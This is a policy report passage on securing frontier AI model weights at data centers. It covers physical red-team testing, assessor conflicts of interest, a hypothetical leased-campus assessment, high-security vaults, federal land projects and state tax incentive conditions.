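**A physical red team** should test the site by trying to break in with the owner's permission. Its target should be a dummy file or drive, so that no real weights leave the building. Everyone with authority over the site has to approve the test, which is complicated on a leased campus. At a site with armed guards, a missing approval could get a tester killed. In 2019, a sheriff in Iowa had two testers arrested at a county courthouse. The state's court administration had hired them, but the county, which controlled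 the building, hadn't agreed to the test.

NIST's draft criticizes traditional audits for relying on snapshots of systems that change constantly. A site should repeat the relevant steps of the assessment when a new tenant, owner or guard company arrives, a hall opens, installers replace the hardware, or the lab brings in a much more capable model. If ten halls open two months apart, the campus will keep changing for 18 months, and a single assessment at the start will soon be out of date.

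### How much a red team can prove

One successful break-in shows that a site has a problem, but failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it is secure. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how high p could be and still leave a 5% chance that every attempt fails.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Success rate that the results can't rule out |
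|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |

Three failed attempts by a test team are very little evidence that a site is secure. The團 team would have to fail 14 times in a row before the site could be reasonably confident that a similar attack succeeds less than a fifth of the time. The same calculation applies to alarm drills, which cost much less. A site that runs one drill a week can have 59 results in just over a year.

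The skill of the testing team matters as much as the number of attempts. A lab could afford to imitate RAND's OC3 attackers and even match the $10 million budget of an OC4 team, but private testers can't intercept telephone calls or offer their agents legal cover. Nobody can realistically hire a team to imitate an OC5 operation.

Testers can partly make up for this by starting with advantages that a state would have to work for, such as the drawings, a valid badge or the help of an employee. If they still fail, the result is more reassuring than a failed attempt without those advantages. But the test still covers only the methods they know. Above SL3, an assessor has to rely more on checking the design and the number of independent layers.

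### Who should do the checking

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, they describe four ways to organize checks on AI developers and rate the security each would probably achieve.

| Approach | Who checks | Expected security | Main weakness |
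|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards | Government inspectors and testers | High | Heavy costs for industry |
| Approval for federal use | Outside assessors | Medium | Covers only companies that want federal business |
| Industry certification | Outside assessors and an industry committee | Medium to low | Rules may be lenient to attract members |
| Self-regulation with government help | Mostly the companies | Low | Uneven practices |

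The ratings are judgments, since none of the four exists yet in the form described. Government could also take on its role gradually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first report their cyber and physical protections. Requirements would then become stricter over time, and inspections might follow. The paper adds that companies at the top of the scale may need help from intelligence and security agencies.

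Under the SL5 draft, the company's own security chief or site security manager certifies the building. This person knows the site well and can act quickly, but works for executives who want it open. By the earlier estimate, delaying one of ten equal halls on a $50 billion campus costs about $83 million a month. An officer who refused to certify a hall because of faulty shielding would be under great pressure to accept a promise to fix it later.

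Outside assessors have a milder version of the same conflict, because the company they judge may decide whether to hire them again. There are also few of them, so the people best able to judge a site often help write the standards or sell the tests. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank possible improvements in AI security. Audit protocols for AI companies and systems came seventh in importance, and specifications for top-tier red teams came second in cost-effectiveness. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red-team tests. The paper discloses that the company could profit from the recommendations, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. Two of the three are also credited as contributors to the SL5 draft.

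A few contract terms reduce the assessor's conflict of interest. The lab, not the landlord, should choose the outside assessor and pay a fixed fee whatever the result. The assessor should report to both the lab's board and its security officer, and weights should enter the hall only after the board and the officer have approved in writing. The lab should also change assessors every few years. This seems good enough for SL3. For SL4 and above, government testers should take part, since they know more about how foreign intelligence services operate.

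### A worked example: a leased one-gigawatt campus

In this hypothetical example, a landlord is building a $50 billion campus with ten halls of 100 megawatts each. A cloud company leases all of them and installs the servers. A lab rents nine halls, and another customer uses hall 4. Halls 1 to 4 are finished, while halls 5 to 10 have been designed but not built. The lab has run released models in halls 1 to 3 for three months. It now wants to train its next model there, which calls for SL4.

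The landlord has a clean SOC 2 report, but it covers only halls 1 and 2 and excludes the guard company. The assessors accept the report's evidence on cameras and visitor records and test the rest themselves. The network diagram shows that technicians can restart the lab's servers from the cloud company's control room, so the assessors include that room in the protected area.

The site has received 60,000 drives for the lab's halls. The assessors find 57,400 in servers and 1,900 in storage, along with destruction records for another 686, so 14 are missing. All 14 were encrypted, and the lab has kept the keys elsewhere, so the loss probably didn't expose a model. The red team tries to get in four times and succeeds once, through a service corridor with only one locked door.

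The table gives the main findings for halls 1 to 3. The levels follow RAND's lists and the SL5 draft, except that the example requires a complete count of drives for SL3.

| Requirement | Level | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other organization uses the machines | SL3 | Only the lab uses them | Met |
| Two locked doors or checkpoints on every path | SL3 | One corridor has a single door | Fixable after opening |
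| Guards from the lab or a high-end firm | SL3 | Landlord's low-cost contractor | Fixable after opening |
| Monthly searches for unauthorized devices | SL3 | Searches every three months | Fixable after opening |
| Screening every six months | SL3 | 31 of 240 people have no current check | Fixable after opening |
| Every drive accounted for | SL3 | 14 missing | Fixable after opening |
| No thin walls shared with others | SL4 | Met in halls 1 and 2; hall 3 shares one with hall 4 | Hall 3 fixable only by rebuilding |
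| No outside staff in the protected area | SL4 | Pumps and electrical panels need outside technicians and are inside the halls | Fixable only by rebuilding |
| Hardware cap on outgoing data | SL4 | None | Fixable after opening |
| Five-minute alarm response | SL5 | Six to 11 minutes | Fixable after opening |
| Continuous ICD 705 barrier | SL5 | Light metal panels with large gaps | Fixable only by rebuilding |
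| Radio shielding for the halls | SL5 | None | Fixable only by rebuilding |

The lab can't replace the guards unless the landlord agrees. It could solve the problem of hall 3's wall without construction by also renting hall 4, but only if the other customer would leave. The cap on outgoing data is easy to install but would prevent the halls from training a model together with a distant site.

Halls 1 to 3 are at SL2 today. They could support SL3 within a few months if the lab closes all five gaps at that level. If the assessors are 90% sure of each fix, and the fixes succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five work is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If all the failures would have the same cause, such as one careless manager, the chance could be as high as 90%. The assessors should therefore report "SL2 now, probably SL3 after repairs" and retest before anyone relies on SL3. Their rating covers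 only theft through the building, so a weakness in the lab's software could still keep the whole system below SL3.

SL4 isn't practical in the three finished halls. Emptying them for six months to move the pumps and panels would cost about $1.5 billion in lost use, not counting construction. SL4 is much more feasible in halls 5 to 10, because the designer can still put that equipment in an outside corridor and thicken the walls. The lab should keep halls 1 to 3 for released models, make the repairs for SL3, and train its next model elsewhere until a new hall has passed an SL4 assessment.

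## Separate high-security facilities

The lab in the last example could bring every campus it uses up to SL4, or it could keep its most sensitive weights in a few specially built vaults and leave the regional sites at SL2 or SL3. The vaults would probably cost less, because the lab would pay for shielding, cleared staff and armed guards at only a few sites. Whether they would protect a model depends mostly on how many people use it.

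### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's August 2026 report proposes a purpose-built SL5 site that only runs finished models. The design splits the computer system into strictly separated parts. For example, one might receive questions, another hold the weights and run the model, and a third check the answers. An attacker who took over the part that receives questions would have no direct access to the weights.

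Data diodes connect the parts. These one-way links often have a light source at one end and only a detector at the other. An attacker who sends a malicious message through a diode gets no reply over that link, but neither does a legitimate sender. Because the legitimate sender can't tell whether a message arrived, the system has to send duplicates or error-correcting data. The model's answers still have to leave through an outgoing diode, and stolen weights could leave the same way, so the site also needs to limit and check what it sends out.

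Engineers would formally verify the rules for passing messages between the parts, which means proving mathematically that the rules work as specified in every case instead of testing a sample. The proof covers only what the specification describes, so it wouldn't reveal a bribed guard or a chip that differs from its drawings. Formal verification is also practical only for small, simple systems. Nevo notes that leading labs can have billions of lines of code, far too much to verify. RAND therefore wants designers to build the site for one purpose, with as few features as possible, from the overall concept down to the circuits.

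This simplicity makes the site inconvenient to use. Comer and Young's March design makes similar choices. It accepts service delays and interruptions, uses fixed software with no networking, restricts what anyone may bring in, and keeps few people on site. A lab that normally improves its software every week could not do so at such a site. A new model with a different architecture might need new software and new proofs.

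An intelligence agency could accept these limits, and its site could be fairly small. A 10-megawatt site could power 5,000 accelerators if each used 2 kilowatts, including cooling. If one copy of the 2-terabyte model needed 16 accelerators, the site could run about 310 copies at once. At $50 million per megawatt, the rate for the earlier example campus, it would cost about $500 million before any extra security.

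### Nevo's plan for government-owned sites

Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 report, argued in 2025 that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top state operation. RAND's later design offers the defense but not the full use. Nevo also thought companies were unlikely to build such a facility without government support, and proposed that the government proceed in stages:

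1. The Defense, Energy and Commerce departments study whether an SL5 data center is feasible. They look for existing government and commercial buildings that they could convert, and work out construction requirements and legal powers.
2. The Defense or Energy Department funds or builds small pilot sites that run models but don't do pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.
3. Agencies and companies build full-scale SL5 facilities together, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

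The government would own the full-scale facilities, and public-private partnerships would operate them, as they do the Energy Department's national laboratories. The Defense Department would handle physical security, and intelligence agencies would watch for foreign spies. Nevo also wants government teams to attack strategically important AI systems every three months, using hacking, break-ins, and insider credentials.

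Tens of billions of dollars would buy a substantial site but not one of the largest. The Energy Department's Paducah project, described below, will cost more than $100 billion for 1.8 gigawatts, or about $56 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, $30 billion would pay for roughly 540 megawatts, before any spending on security.

Nevo's plan doesn't require labs to move in immediately. The aim is to have SL5 facilities ready in case a model becomes strategically important. The government could later require labs to use them, offer incentives to do so, or leave the choice to the labs. This is sensible because construction takes years and a model's capabilities can surprise its makers.

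The pilot sites would run sensitive work for government clients and serve as "emergency" facilities for models that are found after training to need better protection. The government work would keep the sites from sitting idle. An idle $500 million site would waste about $100 million a year if its equipment lasted five years.

Moving a model in an emergency would be physically easy, because the weights fit on a portable drive. Finding and destroying every checkpoint and backup left behind would be much harder, and the move can't undo a theft that has already happened. An emergency site with fixed software might also be unable to run the new model, so the lab should test the move in advance with a less sensitive model that has the same architecture.

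### What federal land offers

Some federal sites have advantages that a private developer would struggle to buy. In a 2025 request for information about AI infrastructure, the Department of Energy listed "secure locations" among the potential attractions of its land. Its Savannah River Site in South Carolina covers 310 square miles. If it were circular, a building at the center would be almost ten miles from the edge, with plenty of room for guards to detect intruders and for stray signals to fade. However, a developer may get a plot near a public road instead.

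Several federal projects were under way in 2026:

- **Paducah, Kentucky:** Brookfield, an investment company, will develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus on a former uranium enrichment site, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Construction should finish in 2031.
- **Savannah River:** The government chose the contractor Amentum in July to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).
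- **Oak Ridge, Tennessee:** The Energy Department has turned down the proposals it received, at least for now, to concentrate on Paducah and a site in Ohio (Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*).
- **Fort Bliss, Texas, and Dugway Proving Ground, Utah:** The Army has conditionally chosen the investment firm Carlyle and the data center company CyrusOne to build projects of about $2 billion each (李, in *以土地换算力*, citing the Financial Times). The Army would receive computing capacity in exchange for the land.
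- **Nine more Army bases:** The Army is offering 25-year leases and will take proposals until January 18, 2027, according to Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*. It will reject any proposal for a data center without a power plant.

The Air Force also sought developers for more than 3,000 acres of land on five bases in 2025, and later for about 4,700 acres in Alaska, according to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF takes steps for potential Alaskan AI data centers*.

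These projects are mostly ordinary commercial data centers on government land. The law firm Perkins Coie compares four Energy Department solicitations in *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*. The solicitations offered land "as is" and included no government purchase of computing. The announcements mostly cover power, water, jobs and money, and don't specify a security level for model weights.

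The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which covered the Oak Ridge land, shows the security terms a federal lease can contain. Bidders had to be US companies with majority domestic ownership. The department would check for undue foreign influence before choosing a tenant and throughout the lease, and the tenant would have to report changes such as new foreign owners within 15 business days of learning of them. The tenant could not sublet or transfer the lease without written approval. These terms control ownership more tightly than the CoreWeave lease does. But the land came with no site-specific security, and the tenant had to pay for any fence the department considered necessary.

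A military base's guards may not protect a data center on its land. According to the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*, the service will try to "move the fence" so that workers can reach the data center without passing through base security. If that isn't feasible, the workers will have to meet the base's security requirements.

Moving the fence helps the base and speeds up construction. In Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* (2025), Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warns that letting many outsiders onto bases could enable espionage and sabotage. A separate entrance reduces that danger to the base but leaves the data center relying on its own guards. A lab that expects military protection should have the lease specify who guards the outer boundary, who answers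 alarms and how quickly they must arrive.

At the new Army sites, developers have to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, as Udinmwen reports in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (2026). The Air Force wants first refusal on power from a data center's dedicated plant during a grid outage. A lab should find out whether enough power would remain for its doors, alarms and cooling, because an attacker might cause an outage to weaken them.

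### A hardened hall on a commercial campus

A lab can also build a vault inside a campus that it already uses. The table compares this with the other options.

| Option | Owner | What it could run | When it could open |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's inference site | Government or private | Finished models with fixed software | After detailed design and prototypes |
| Nevo's full-scale facility | Government | Training and finished models | After a feasibility study and pilots |
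| Private data center on federal land | Private | Whatever the lease and its security allow | From fiscal year 2027 at Fort Bliss; 2031 at Paducah |
| Hardened hall | Lab or landlord | Training and finished models, within the hall's limits | With the rest of the campus, plus time for testing |

The hardened hall's main advantage is that it can protect a model during training. A separate inference site receives the weights only after training, by which time they may have been exposed for months. If the training campus is at SL2, a thief can steal a late checkpoint before the finished model reaches the inference site. A lab that relies on a separate inference site therefore still needs a secure place to train.

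A hall also suits research better. Thiergart and colleagues want security standards for frontier AI development to be optimized for productivity, but RAND's design gives up much of that productivity. Researchers could work in an ordinary office next to the hall and send approved code into it, although the limits on outgoing data would still slow them down.

Hardening a hall costs little compared with the machines inside it. By the earlier estimates, 125,000 square feet of secure construction costs up to $125 million. A 100-megawatt hall on a $50 billion campus costs about $5 billion, so even if it needed twice that area, the secure construction would cost no more than 5% of the hall's price. The campus also has a power connection, whereas a new federal site may take years to get one. That delay matters because the SL5 Task Force wants SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029, before Paducah is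 due to be finished.

A hardened hall on a campus can be harder to protect because thousands of construction workers may be building the hall next door, and a landlord may control the road and the power. Private guards also lack the government's legal powers and access to intelligence. Still, a hardened hall on a single-tenant campus seems the best choice for most labs at SL4. An isolated site with government help looks stronger for SL5, but nobody has built an SL5 facility of either kind, so this comparison is based only on designs.

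### Models with many users

A high-security facility protects a model's weights well only if they stay inside it. As an invented example, suppose a lab has two such facilities, each with a 1% chance of a successful theft per year, and 20 regional sites, each with a 5% chance. If thefts are independent, the chance of at least one per year is about 2% when the weights are kept only in the two facilities and about 65% when they are also stored at all the regional sites.

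| Where the model runs | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Two vaults only | 1 − 0.99² = 2% |
| Twenty regional sites only | 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% |
| Both | 1 − (0.99² × 0.95²⁰) = 65% |
| Ten regional sites only | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% |

Adding vaults does not protect a model that also runs at regional sites, because a thief will steal it from wherever is easier. Running the model at fewer regional sites helps much more. The number of sites matters more than the number of copies, since even the small vault described earlier would hold hundreds of copies behind the same walls.

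A lab might therefore try to serve all its customers from a few very large high-security facilities. Distance would add little delay. A signal in a fiber cable travels about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a round trip to a site 4,000 kilometers away takes 40 milliseconds, which few people would notice in an answer that takes several seconds to write. But so few sites may not have enough power to serve every customer, and an outage at one would interrupt service for many people.

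The limit on outgoing data is a more basic problem. People read about 25 characters per second, so a 1-megabit-per-second line, which carries 125,000 characters per second, could supply about 5,000 people reading at once. A service with 10 million people reading at once would need a connection 2,000 times as fast, and a thief with full use of it could send out the 2-terabyte model in a little over two hours instead of 185 days. Stronger physical barriers don't change this, so a public service has to rely on checking outgoing data.

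Vaults are still useful for a model that the lab will release later. In the earlier example, a theft three months before release gained the thief nine months. Keeping the weights safe until release would cut that to six at most. The protection lasts much longer for a model that will only ever be available to a few approved customers. A lab could also keep its strongest model in the vault and use it to train a weaker one for the regional sites, so a thief there would get only the weaker model.

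Keeping weights in few places would also help inspectors if countries ever agree to limit AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspectors would have to monitor every running copy of a model, which is more feasible if the weights stay in the data center that trained them and perhaps a few others. Another party would need to be able to verify that security at those sites could stop insiders. The paper warns that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years.

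Better hardware might eventually remove the need to choose between vaults and wide deployment. Gekker and colleagues describe a "secure weight module", a proposed tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing with them. It would have no general-purpose software and accept only a few kinds of request. Each device would be a small vault that a lab could install at any site. The experts they consulted ranked the module eighth in importance among possible improvements.

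A frontier model would need the computing power of many accelerators inside that tamper-resistant boundary, so the module is difficult to build. Until it exists, labs can combine confidential computing with good guards and locks at regional sites. The security company Irregular and Anthropic have published a white paper on designing confidential systems for running models.

### Government control and concentrated targets

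A lab that moves its best model into a government building gives the government power over that model. Under the Oak Ridge terms, the government would be an ordinary landlord, but officials could still enter at reasonable times, end the lease under certain conditions, and keep the buildings afterwards without paying for them. In a facility of the kind Nevo proposes, the government might also be able to decide which models run and who uses them, or copy the weights for its own purposes. Foreign customers might not trust such a service. Pettyjohn worries instead that the government may never regain control of the military land it leases to companies.

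Government involvement still seems necessary for SL5, since companies can't match a state's intelligence on foreign spies. One way to limit the danger is for the government to guard the building while the lab holds the keys that unlock the weights, so neither could run or copy the model alone without breaking the rules. The lab should also have a contractual right to remove its model, and someone outside the agency that runs the site should hear disputes. These safeguards would be weaker in an emergency, when a government might use legal powers to demand the keys.

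Critics can also object that using only a few high-security facilities gives attackers a short list of targets. A foreign state can mount only a handful of OC5 operations a year, and a building that holds the best models would be an obvious target. The risk is greater if several labs share the building, because one corrupt guard or faulty lock could expose all their models. Labs that share a building should at least have separate halls, keys and custodians.

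Concentration is probably still worthwhile against theft, because spreading the same unreleased model over 20 weaker sites would give an attacker 20 easier targets. The objection to concentration is stronger for sabotage. A missile, a fire or a long power failure at the only vault could stop important work for a year, and the Gulf strikes showed that spare copies in the same region may not help. Two vaults far apart, each able to take over the other's most urgent work, would be much safer than one. The lab could also store an encrypted backup at a separate guarded site with no accelerators or keys.

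## What incentive programs ask for now

Governments offer data centers many incentives besides federal land. Most of the help comes from states, which generally ask a company to spend a certain amount and create a few jobs in return. Very few programs require the company to explain how the building will protect what is inside it.

### Kinds of help and who gets it

At least 38 states offer tax incentives specifically for data centers, according to the North Dakota Legislature's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026). The most common is an exemption from sales tax on servers, cooling systems and other equipment. Many states exempt replacements too, so the savings recur. Fourteen states also exempt the electricity a data center uses, and 11 reduce its property tax. Illinois adds an income tax credit worth 20% of construction workers' wages, according to Hong's *Big tech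 is investing millions in data centers* (2026).

These exemptions can outlast several generations of hardware. Illinois's exemption runs for up to 20 years, and Kentucky has created one that runs for 50, according to FBT Gibbons' *From Incentives to Moratoriums*.

Several companies can claim tax exemptions for a single site. Texas lets the owner, operator and occupant each register for its exemption, and Virginia extends its exemption to a data center's tenants. On a leased campus, the company that buys the servers probably saves the most, even if another company hires the guards. Virginia also lets companies use the exemption before they meet their investment and job targets, according to the *Virginia Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Information Packet* from VEDP, the state's economic development agency.

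A utility helps a data center when it spreads the cost of new power lines across all its customers. States are starting to end this practice. Alabama, Florida and Tennessee passed laws in 2026 to make large data centers cover their own costs. According to Colliers' *Navigating the New Standard*, Texas regulators have proposed a fee of $50,000 per megawatt for projects above 75 megawatts. A one-gigawatt campus would pay $50 million.

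Local governments can also offer cheap land and quick permits. Public loans go more often to the power plant than to the data center it supplies. In November 2025, for example, the US Energy Department lent $1 billion to help restart a Three Mile Island reactor whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy.

### Terms and costs in five states

The table compares the main terms in five states. The terms come from the Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *State Sales Tax Exemption for Qualifying Data Centers*, Wingfield's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), the Kansas Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 98*, the Minnesota Legislature (2025) and the Washington State Legislature.

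| State | Minimum investment | Minimum jobs | How long it lasts | Security terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | $200 million in five years; $500 million for large projects | 20; 40 for large projects | 10 or 15 years; 20 for large projects | Restricted access, cameras, electronic systems |
| Virginia | $150 million | 50 | Until 2035, or as late as 2050 with more investment and jobs | None among the main terms |
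| Kansas | $250 million by the fifth year of operation | 20 | 20 years | State review of equipment and software |
| Minnesota, large sites | $250 million in five years | None | Up to 35 years | None |
| Washington, rural counties | None, but at least 20,000 square feet for servers | 35, or fewer at small sites | Until 2048 at the latest | "Enhanced" security, such as guards or cameras |

An AI campus meets these thresholds easily. The $50 billion campus in the earlier example would meet the basic Texas investment threshold after spending 0.4% of its budget. The 57 jobs guaranteed at Abilene exceed the number Texas requires even of a large project.

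The cost to the states has grown with the buildout. According to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), companies saved about $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2024 and $1.9 billion in 2025. Wingfield gives $928.6 million for 2023. Companies reported the two later figures, which the state did not independently validate. The 2025 savings equal about 4% of what the companies invested in Virginia that year. At that rate, a $50 billion campus would save $2 billion, and more whenever it replaced its servers.

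Virginia's tax department and the legislature's auditors disagree about whether the state gets this money back. The department's report estimates $1.70 in tax revenue for each dollar of savings, while the auditors estimated 48 cents in 2024. Much of the difference is local tax. If only state revenue counts, the department's figures give about 53 cents. Its method also favors the program by comparing five years of revenue with one year of savings.

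Figures for other states are harder to find. An opinion column, Bloomberg Government's *AI Boom Should Prompt States to Rein in Data Center Tax Losses* (2025), says projected losses in Texas rose from $157 million to over $1 billion in less than two years. Hong cites Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, which found that at least 14 states don't disclose their losses.

### The 2026 rollbacks

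By June 2026, about two dozen of the 38 states were considering cutting back their incentives, according to Bloomberg Tax's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026). Several have acted:

- **Arizona** stopped taking applications for its sales tax exemption from July 2026 until the end of June 2029, as MultiState, a firm that tracks state laws, reports.
- **Illinois and Ohio** paused their incentives on their governors' orders.
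- **Maine** barred data centers from certain business incentives, according to the law firm Vorys.
- **Washington** ended its exemption for replacement servers in July (E&E News' *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives* describes the change). The governor now wants to end the remaining exemption for new data centers as well, according to Robinson (2026), in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*.
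- **Virginia** kept its exemption but added a two-year tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity data centers use. A one-gigawatt campus running constantly would owe about $96 million a year, unless the statewide cap of $600 million reduced its share.

Texas may follow. Its governor has promised to work with the legislature in 2027 to repeal the state's exemption.

Companies seem to care about these decisions. The Franklin News-Post's *With state budget blessed, Stack advances Southern Virginia project* reports that Stack Infrastructure moved ahead with a $100 billion project after Virginia kept its exemption. Companies have a reason to exaggerate how much they need a tax break, but the state's auditors came to a similar view in 2019, estimating that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it.

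States that keep their incentives are attaching more conditions, mostly on energy, water, the environment and wages. In Minnesota, a large data center must pay construction workers the locally prevailing wage and earn a green-building certificate within three years of opening. If it doesn't earn the certificate in time, it must repay its tax exemption. It also pays an annual fee of $2 million to $5 million, depending on its peak power demand, and no longer gets tax-free electricity. In early 2026, Bloomberg Tax's *States Target Data Center Tax Breaks With Rollbacks, Guardrails* counted at least 27 bills in 14 states that would end incentives or add conditions on energy, water or construction.

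Many legislators also want more openness. Delaware's legislature passed a bill in June to stop public agencies from signing agreements that hide large data center projects from the public, and Washington's governor has proposed a similar ban. These bills respond to real complaints about secret deals, but if a state started to collect security plans, those plans would need an exception. Texas already keeps the contents of its applications confidential, including the site map or building schematic.

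### What states ask about security

Texas, Washington, North Dakota and Minnesota all mention physical security in their tax laws, in nearly the same words, and other states may have similar clauses. A qualifying site has features such as restricted access, video cameras and an electronic entry system. Any commercial data center already has these, so the clauses require no more than SL1 or SL2.

The Texas clause is also hard to enforce. In Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, *Property Used in Certain Data Centers; Temporary Exemption*, it appears in the definition of a data center, next to backup power and fire suppression. The section on revoking an exemption refers to the investment and jobs requirements, which the comptroller audits after five years. A site that removed its cameras might no longer meet the definition, but the audit isn't designed to check for that.

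Minnesota requires a $30 million data center to have "enhanced security" to qualify for its incentives, but the $250 million category it created in 2025 has no such requirement, as the law firm Jones Walker points out. The Minnesota Department of Revenue's *Qualified Data Centers* likewise lists only size and investment as building requirements for the large category. Frontier models are much more likely to run at these large sites.

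Two Texas rules could help a security assessor, though they were probably not written for that purpose. Each qualifying data center may have only one occupant, which can't sublet any of the space or equipment. This excludes ordinary colocation, although a cloud company could presumably be the sole occupant and still sell computing to many customers. The statute also defines the operator as whoever "controls access" to the site, so when an operator registers, the state has a record of which company is responsible for physical access.

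Washington's law has an unusual rule about construction. As of late 2024, servers in shipping containers and other prefabricated units did not qualify for the tax exemption at newer sites, because the law does not treat them as installed in a building. A building must be fully enclosed, with either a weather-resistant exterior or concrete or masonry walls that meet the building code. Factory-made modules like Crusoe's would fail this test, and a tent might too. The rule shows that a state can use tax law to influence how companies build, though it doesn't require anything close to a Red Zone.

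Kansas has the strictest security condition of these states. Before a data center gets any state aid, the Kansas Intelligence Fusion Center, which analyzes threats to the state, evaluates its equipment and software. The center's oversight board can then approve the project, require changes or reject it. The Kansas Department of Commerce says the review also covers who owns the project and what it is for, and its *Data Center Sales Tax Exemption Program (SB98)* (2025) describes the review as one of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure risk.

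A review like this could catch a door controller or network switch from a risky supplier. It has several limits as a protection for weights:

- The board asks whether the site would threaten the state's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid. A data center could pass even if a thief could easily walk out with a drive.
- The law covers equipment and software but doesn't mention guards, walls or the vetting of technicians.
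- The board has to approve a project only once, before the award. The exemption lasts 20 years, during which the owner will probably replace the servers several times.

If a company breaks its agreement with Kansas and doesn't fix the problem within 120 days, the state's commerce secretary can demand repayment of some or all of the tax savings. The secretary could write the board's required changes into the agreement, so that ignoring them would trigger this clawback. But officials must give a company 60 days' written notice before inspecting its records, which is enough time to put them in order. The state doesn't seem to have published how many projects the board has reviewed or rejected.

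Incentive programs focus more on foreign ownership than on buildings. Colliers, a real estate company, summarizes several recent laws. Nebraska bars "foreign adversarial companies" from some of its incentives. Florida requires applicants to swear under penalty of perjury that they aren't controlled by a foreign country the law covers. Texas restricts certain foreign buyers and tenants of property, with fines of up to half the property's market value. These laws make it harder for a hostile government to own a site openly, but they do little to stop a foreign intelligence service from recruiting a technician at an American company.

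Some states enforce technical requirements in their data center incentives, but no state described here enforces a physical security standard as firmly. To get a permanent exemption in Florida, a data center needs an independent engineer to certify its power load and an independent accountant to certify its investment, according to *New FL Sale Tax Exemption Data Centers*, a guide on a tax website. A companion guide, *Florida Sales Tax Data Center Exemption*, says a site loses the exemption if it can't show a load of 100 megawatts at its next five-year review. Washington requires full repayment plus a 10% penalty if a newly built data center fails to get its green-building certificate.

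### Federal orders and permits

President Biden's January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure came closer than any state program to making public support conditional on securing model weights. It directed the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land to companies that would build frontier AI data centers powered by clean energy. Tenants would have had to follow cyber, supply chain and physical security standards that explicitly covered model weights.

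The Institute for Progress, a think tank, judged these security requirements too weak to stop foreign adversaries from stealing the most important technology. It wanted the Trump administration to issue a stronger order offering companies faster permits and help with power in return for security commitments.

In July 2025, President Trump replaced Biden's order with one that aims to speed up permits and omits the security terms. The new order offers quicker environmental reviews, federal land, and possible loans, grants and tax incentives. A project can qualify if it commits at least $500 million, adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, or "protects national security". A project that qualifies by its size doesn't have to show that it can protect a model.

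The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, but for military and intelligence use. It also says that AI infrastructure should be free of technology from foreign adversaries. The plan is only a statement of intent, and a company can get a permit without following it.

Ordinary federal permits deal with matters such as air pollution, water and wetlands. Defense contracts are a more promising place for security rules. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to develop cyber and physical security requirements for companies that supply it with advanced AI. These requirements would apply through a lab's contract, so whether they covered a site would depend on its defense work rather than on any subsidy it received.

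US policy has been stricter about American chips abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set strict requirements for many foreign data centers, as IFP describes. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025 but still attached security conditions to some large deals. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. A company that installs the same chips in Ohio needs no export license, so it doesn't face these conditions.

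### Britain's AI Growth Zones

Britain offers help to selected places rather than to every company that meets a threshold. The government announced its AI Growth Zones in January 2025 and chose Culham as the first. Applicants for later zones had to show that a site could get at least 500 megawatts of power by 2030. In return, the zones get help with planning permission and priority for grid connections.

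They can also get cheaper electricity. In November 2025, the government announced discounts starting in 2027, of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland and less in northern England. A site in Scotland that drew a constant 500 megawatts would use about 4.4 million megawatt-hours a year and save up to £105 million.

The main published criteria for Britain's AI Growth Zones concern power, land and planning. The government handles security separately. It classified data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, which gives operators more government support during emergencies. A bill introduced in November 2025 extends cybersecurity duties to most data centers of at least 1 megawatt, whether or not they are in a zone. One advantage of this approach is that a company can't avoid the duties by turning down a subsidy. But the bill is mainly meant to keep essential services running, not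 to prevent the theft of weights.

### Security conditions in earlier programs

The US has put security conditions on other kinds of public money. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to help companies build semiconductor factories. For ten years after an award, a recipient may not significantly expand its production of advanced chips in China or certain other countries. It also may not do joint research on sensitive technology with certain foreign organizations. If a recipient breaks these rules, the government can demand the full award back.

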